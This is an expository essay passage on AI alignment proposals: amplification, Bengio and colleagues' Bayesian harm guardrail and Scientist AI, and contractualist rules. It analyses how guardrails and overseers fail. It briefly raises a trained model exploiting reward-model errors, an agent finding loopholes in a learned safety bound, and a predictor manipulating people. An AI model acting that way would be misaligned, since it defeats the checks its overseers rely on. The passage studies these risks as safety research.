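Suppose a verdict depends on 1,000 independent sub-answers, each 99 percent reliable, and a mistake in any of them ruins it. The chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 percent. A tree in which each question splits into two reaches this size in ten levels, with 1,023 questions.

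Christiano and colleagues could watch errors build up because they used five toy problems with known answers. In one of them, a rule σ sends each of up to 64 items to another position in a list, and X has to work out where an item ends up after as many as 63 applications of the rule. A short program took the overseer's place and split each problem roughly in half, for example

σ⁶(x) = σ³(σ³(x))

X was always less accurate than the combined system it imitated. The combined system was slightly less accurate at each depth than X was one level down, because it needed several correct answers from X. But the problems were only five levels deep, and the losses in accuracy stayed manageable. On all five tasks, the method worked nearly as well as ordinary training on correct answers, with at most a modest slowdown. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 queries to the overseer program, while ordinary training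 needed tens of millions of correct answers.

The usual reply to the 0.004 percent figure is that an overseer can correct errors through redundancy. The table shows the results when the overseer asks several copies of X each subquestion and takes the majority answer.

| Copies per subquestion | Chance that the majority is wrong | Chance that all 1,000 majorities are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.004% |
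| 3 | 0.03% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99% |

Using five times the computation to have copies of a network vote on each subquestion almost eliminates errors if the copies make independent mistakes, but copies of the same network often make the same ones. If each subquestion has a 0.1 percent chance of misleading every copy, the chance of getting all 1,000 right cannot exceed 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 percent, however many copies vote.

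Checking an answer by a different method helps more than asking again. In a shortest-path task on a graph, the overseer program queried X for the first stop on the path, then checked whether a link to that stop existed. If there was no link, the program returned a question mark instead of a distance. The check was reliable because it looked up the link in the data rather than relying on X. A comparison of transit designs allows some checks of this kind, such as whether the costs add up, but no lookup can determine how much weight to give noise on a residential street.

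Many verdicts also don't need every sub-answer to be right. If 18 of 20 considerations favour one design, two or three mistakes probably won't change the result. The 0.004 percent figure applies to arguments where every step is essential, such as a long proof without any checks.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not show whether people can split real questions into useful parts. They also expect that in many important applications, developers would fit a reward model to the combined system's verdicts and train X to maximise that model's score. X could then exploit the reward model's errors.

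*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the combined system also inspects the model whenever the model changes. The combined system should be more capable than the model, but because it contains copies of the model, it may share some of the model's blind spots.

### A cautious bound on the probability of harm

The ideal in Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, is a perfect reasoner that weighs many theories of the world at once. A *theory* gives a probability for any set of observations and, for any action an AI agent might take, a probability of harm. After observing data D, the reasoner gives each theory τ a *posterior* probability by Bayes' rule:

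P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) · P(D | τ)

The first factor is the theory's *prior*, its probability before we observe any data, and the second is the probability of the data under the theory. A guardrail then blocks any action whose probability of harm is too high.

Averaging the theories' predictions can hide a serious risk. Consider an invented case with three theories.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm from the action |
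|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 1% |
| C | 10% | 50% |

The average probability of harm is 5.4 percent, but if C is true, the action causes harm half the time. The cautious bound is the highest probability of harm under any *plausible* theory. With the theories ranked from highest posterior to lowest, a theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. With α = 0.05, all three theories are plausible and the bound is 50 percent. With α = 0.2, C is excluded and the bound is 1 percent.

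Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ · P(τ*), where τ* is the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm does not exceed the bound for any action at any time.

1. Because the data come from τ*, the quantity 1/P(τ* | D) does not rise on average as more data arrive.
2. A positive quantity that does not rise on average has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of τ* therefore never falls below δ · P(τ*).
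3. Since α is smaller than that, τ* always counts as plausible, and the highest probability of harm among the plausible theories is at least as high as the one that τ* gives.

Unlike conformal calibration, the theorem does not require new data to resemble old data. But it assumes that the true theory is among those considered and has a prior above zero, that harm has a definition that can be applied within the theories, and that the posterior is exact.

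A small prior also makes the bound extremely cautious. If the prior halves with every bit needed to write a theory down, and the true theory takes 100 bits, its prior is about 10⁻³⁰. For δ = 1 percent, α then has to be below about 10⁻³². Theories with almost no support would still count as plausible, and any of them could block a harmless action by predicting harm from it. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem.

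The guardrail was tested on a toy problem with ten slot machines, in which a payout above a certain limit makes the machine explode. There were only 1,024 possible theories about the payouts, so a computer could work through all of them. With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent, and the bound usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50 percent chance of causing one. Values in between performed about as well as simple averaging.

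Even a guardrail that used the true theory often failed if it allowed actions with up to a 10 percent risk of explosion. If each of 25 actions carries a 10 percent risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93 percent.

### From the exact posterior to a trained predictor

Outside toy problems, nobody can calculate the exact posterior. Bayes' rule requires a sum over every theory, and 100 bits are enough to encode about 10³⁰ different theories. For each proposed action, the cautious bound also requires finding the plausible theory that predicts the most harm. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest training networks to do both, which replaces the exact check with an estimator that their theorem does not cover.

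If the search overlooks a theory, any resulting error would be on the dangerous side, because the omission can lower the maximum but never raise it. In the example with α = 0.05, overlooking theory C lowers the bound from 50 percent to 1 percent. Bengio and colleagues also ask how to prevent the agent from finding loopholes in the learned bound.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) builds on this approach in a research plan for a *Scientist AI*. One component would generate theories, and another would use them to give the probability of any answer to any question. The system would have no goals of its own and could serve as a guardrail for AI agents that do. Its training objective would have a single best solution, in which every answer is the exact posterior probability. A system that reached this solution would have no freedom to adjust its answers to influence people.

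The plan's proponents acknowledge that a trained network will not reach the best solution, but they claim that more computing power reliably makes its answers more accurate. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) assume convergence to the posterior without proving it.

Their main new result concerns the imperfect predictors that training produces along the way. In their design, the training data separate "someone wrote that this drug is safe" from "this drug is safe", so that the predictor does not simply learn to repeat what people say. They give requirements for converting ordinary text into this form but no finished method. Training must also never reward a predictor for what happens after people receive its answers. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit,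 even with a guardrail that uses the predictor's own estimates. They then prove that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R

The possible predictors at the start of training are grouped into bands with similar losses. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and training can multiply the share within a band by at most C. The proof is short, because if no band has a share above C · R, the overall share can't be above it either. The hard part is showing that C and R are small.

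The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that harms 100 users, each through 100 replies that the guardrail wrongly approves. If 1 percent of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They note that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

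This qualification matters because a single flaw, such as failing to recognise slow manipulation, could cause all 10,000 mistakes at once. If one predictor in 1,000 in some band had that flaw, R would be at least 10⁻³. ARC's estimate for 20 features that activate together has the same weakness.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The cautious bound holds for the exact posterior | Proof, if the true theory has a prior above zero |
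| The trained predictor approaches the exact posterior | Assumption |
| A guardrail with the exact posterior is safe over a whole deployment | Assumption |
| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss (small R) | Informal argument |
| Training does not make them much more common (small C) | Informal argument |

Experiments could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none would not confirm it. The theorem also doesn't cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation. These are the most ordinary errors for an estimator that replaces an exact check.

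### Rules in place of an agreement

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* by Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), the ideal is an agreement between people. *Contractualism* is the view that the right decision is one that the affected parties would agree to under suitable conditions. One way to make this precise is the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the arrangement x with the largest product

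Δu₁(x) · Δu₂(x) · … · Δu_N(x)

where Δuᵢ(x) is how much person i gains compared with having no agreement. If one arrangement gives two people gains of 6 and 1, and another gives them 3 each, the products are 6 and 9. The second arrangement wins, although its total gain is smaller.

An AI system cannot convene a negotiation for every decision, so Levine and colleagues propose a set of substitutes. The system could simulate the negotiation, consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or follow a rule that summarises earlier agreements. It should choose the method m with the highest expected value of

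Δu₁(xₘ) · … · Δu_N(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)

where xₘ is the arrangement that the method leads to and C is its cost in computation, time and information. Suppose that in an ordinary case, a rule has an expected benefit of 8 and a cost of 0.1, and a simulated negotiation has a benefit of 9 and a cost of 2. The rule wins by 7.9 to 7. In an unusual case where the rule's expected benefit is only 3, the negotiation wins by 7 to 2.9. The system therefore deliberates more when it expects the improvement to be worth more than the extra cost.

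To apply this formula, the system has to estimate how good each method's result would be before running it. If an unusual case looks ordinary, the system will follow the rule, much as a two-stage screen clears a harmful request that looks harmless. The choice of method can also depend on the units. Doubling the scale on which ten people's gains are measured multiplies the product by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The best arrangement stays the same, but the computation used for deliberation becomes negligible by comparison, so someone has to decide how much computation a given amount of mutual benefit is worth.

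In their experiment, Levine and colleagues replaced the formula by prompting language models to judge how unusual a case was and how much was at stake, and then either apply a rule or simulate a negotiation. The main test had 120 easy cases and 120 hard ones. In the hard cases, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. In one case, an AI agent had to decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator it could not reach.

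Models that always applied rules used little computation but did badly on the hard cases. Models that always simulated a negotiation were nearly perfect but wrote the longest answers. Letting the model choose gave results in between, and it seemed to help the smallest of the four models most.

However, Levine and colleagues wrote the correct answers themselves, based on the agreement a simulated negotiation should reach, and nobody asked an actual collaborator about the file. The near-perfect scores therefore show that the models' simulated negotiations matched the researchers' reasoning, but not that either matched what real people would agree to.

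Researchers could carry out a small version of this ideal by bringing affected people together, letting them negotiate, and comparing the outcome with the model's prediction. The outcome would only approximate the ideal, because real negotiators have limited time and unequal power.

### Whether a good ideal justifies its approximation

All three proposals invite the same argument:

1. If someone could run the ideal procedure, people should trust its verdicts.
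2. The trained system's verdicts are usually close to those of the ideal.
3. They stay close on the inputs that matter most, including inputs that an optimiser or an opponent has selected.
4. People should therefore trust the trained system's verdicts.

The theory behind each proposal mostly supports the first premise. The Bayesian proposal has a theorem to support it. For contractualism, Levine and colleagues acknowledge that there are other views of what an agreement should maximise. For amplification, the premise requires that many small, separate consultations together produce good judgment. Christiano and colleagues point out in its favour that human organisations often outperform individuals, though some questions may need one person to consider everything together.

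The second premise needs evidence about the network itself. The first premise does not support it, because a theorem about the exact posterior remains true however badly a network approximates that posterior.

Some of that evidence can come from problems where researchers know the ideal answer and hide it from the system, as in the permutation task, the slot machines and the experiments with gold reward models. Failure on such a problem is strong evidence against a method, since real problems are usually harder, but success is weaker evidence in its favor because the toy problems leave out likely causes of failure. For example, the permutation task provided a perfect way to split every question, and the slot-machine test always included the true theory among its 1,024. Researchers could make these tests more informative by giving the overseer program some bad ways of splitting questions,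 or by removing the true theory and counting how often the bound fails.

When the true answer is unknown, developers can rerun a sample of cases with ten or a hundred times as much computation. If many verdicts change, the original ones were not close to the ideal. Stable verdicts are less informative, because more computation does not always expose an error. For example, KataGo still lost most of its games against the adversary at ten million visits per move.

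Inconsistent answers also reveal errors. If a predictor gives a 2 percent chance that an action will cause harm and a 90 percent chance that it will not, the total is 8 points too low, so at least one of the answers is off by 4 points or more. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose related tests with paraphrases, translations and contradictions. These tests can show that an error is at least a certain size but not that it is small, because a predictor that answered 2 and 98 percent for every dangerous action would pass.

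Supporters of these proposals can fairly reply that developers already rely on reward models trained on hurried human ratings, often without saying what ideal the ratings approximate. With a clear ideal, developers at least know what a better label would look like and how to use extra computation to get one. This is a good reason to prefer one training method to another, but an operator cannot learn from it how often the resulting system will approve something unsafe.

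The third premise is the hardest to test. Testers can search for inputs on which the system fails, as they did with KataGo, but in Go the final score shows who lost. If a predictor gives a harmless-looking plan a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster, the testers may have found a false alarm or a danger they had missed. Experts can label a few such cases more accurately by investigating them for weeks, but they cannot do this for every suspicious prediction that an automated search finds. If the testers train a network to sort the predictions, that network will also have an unmeasured gap between its output and the truth.
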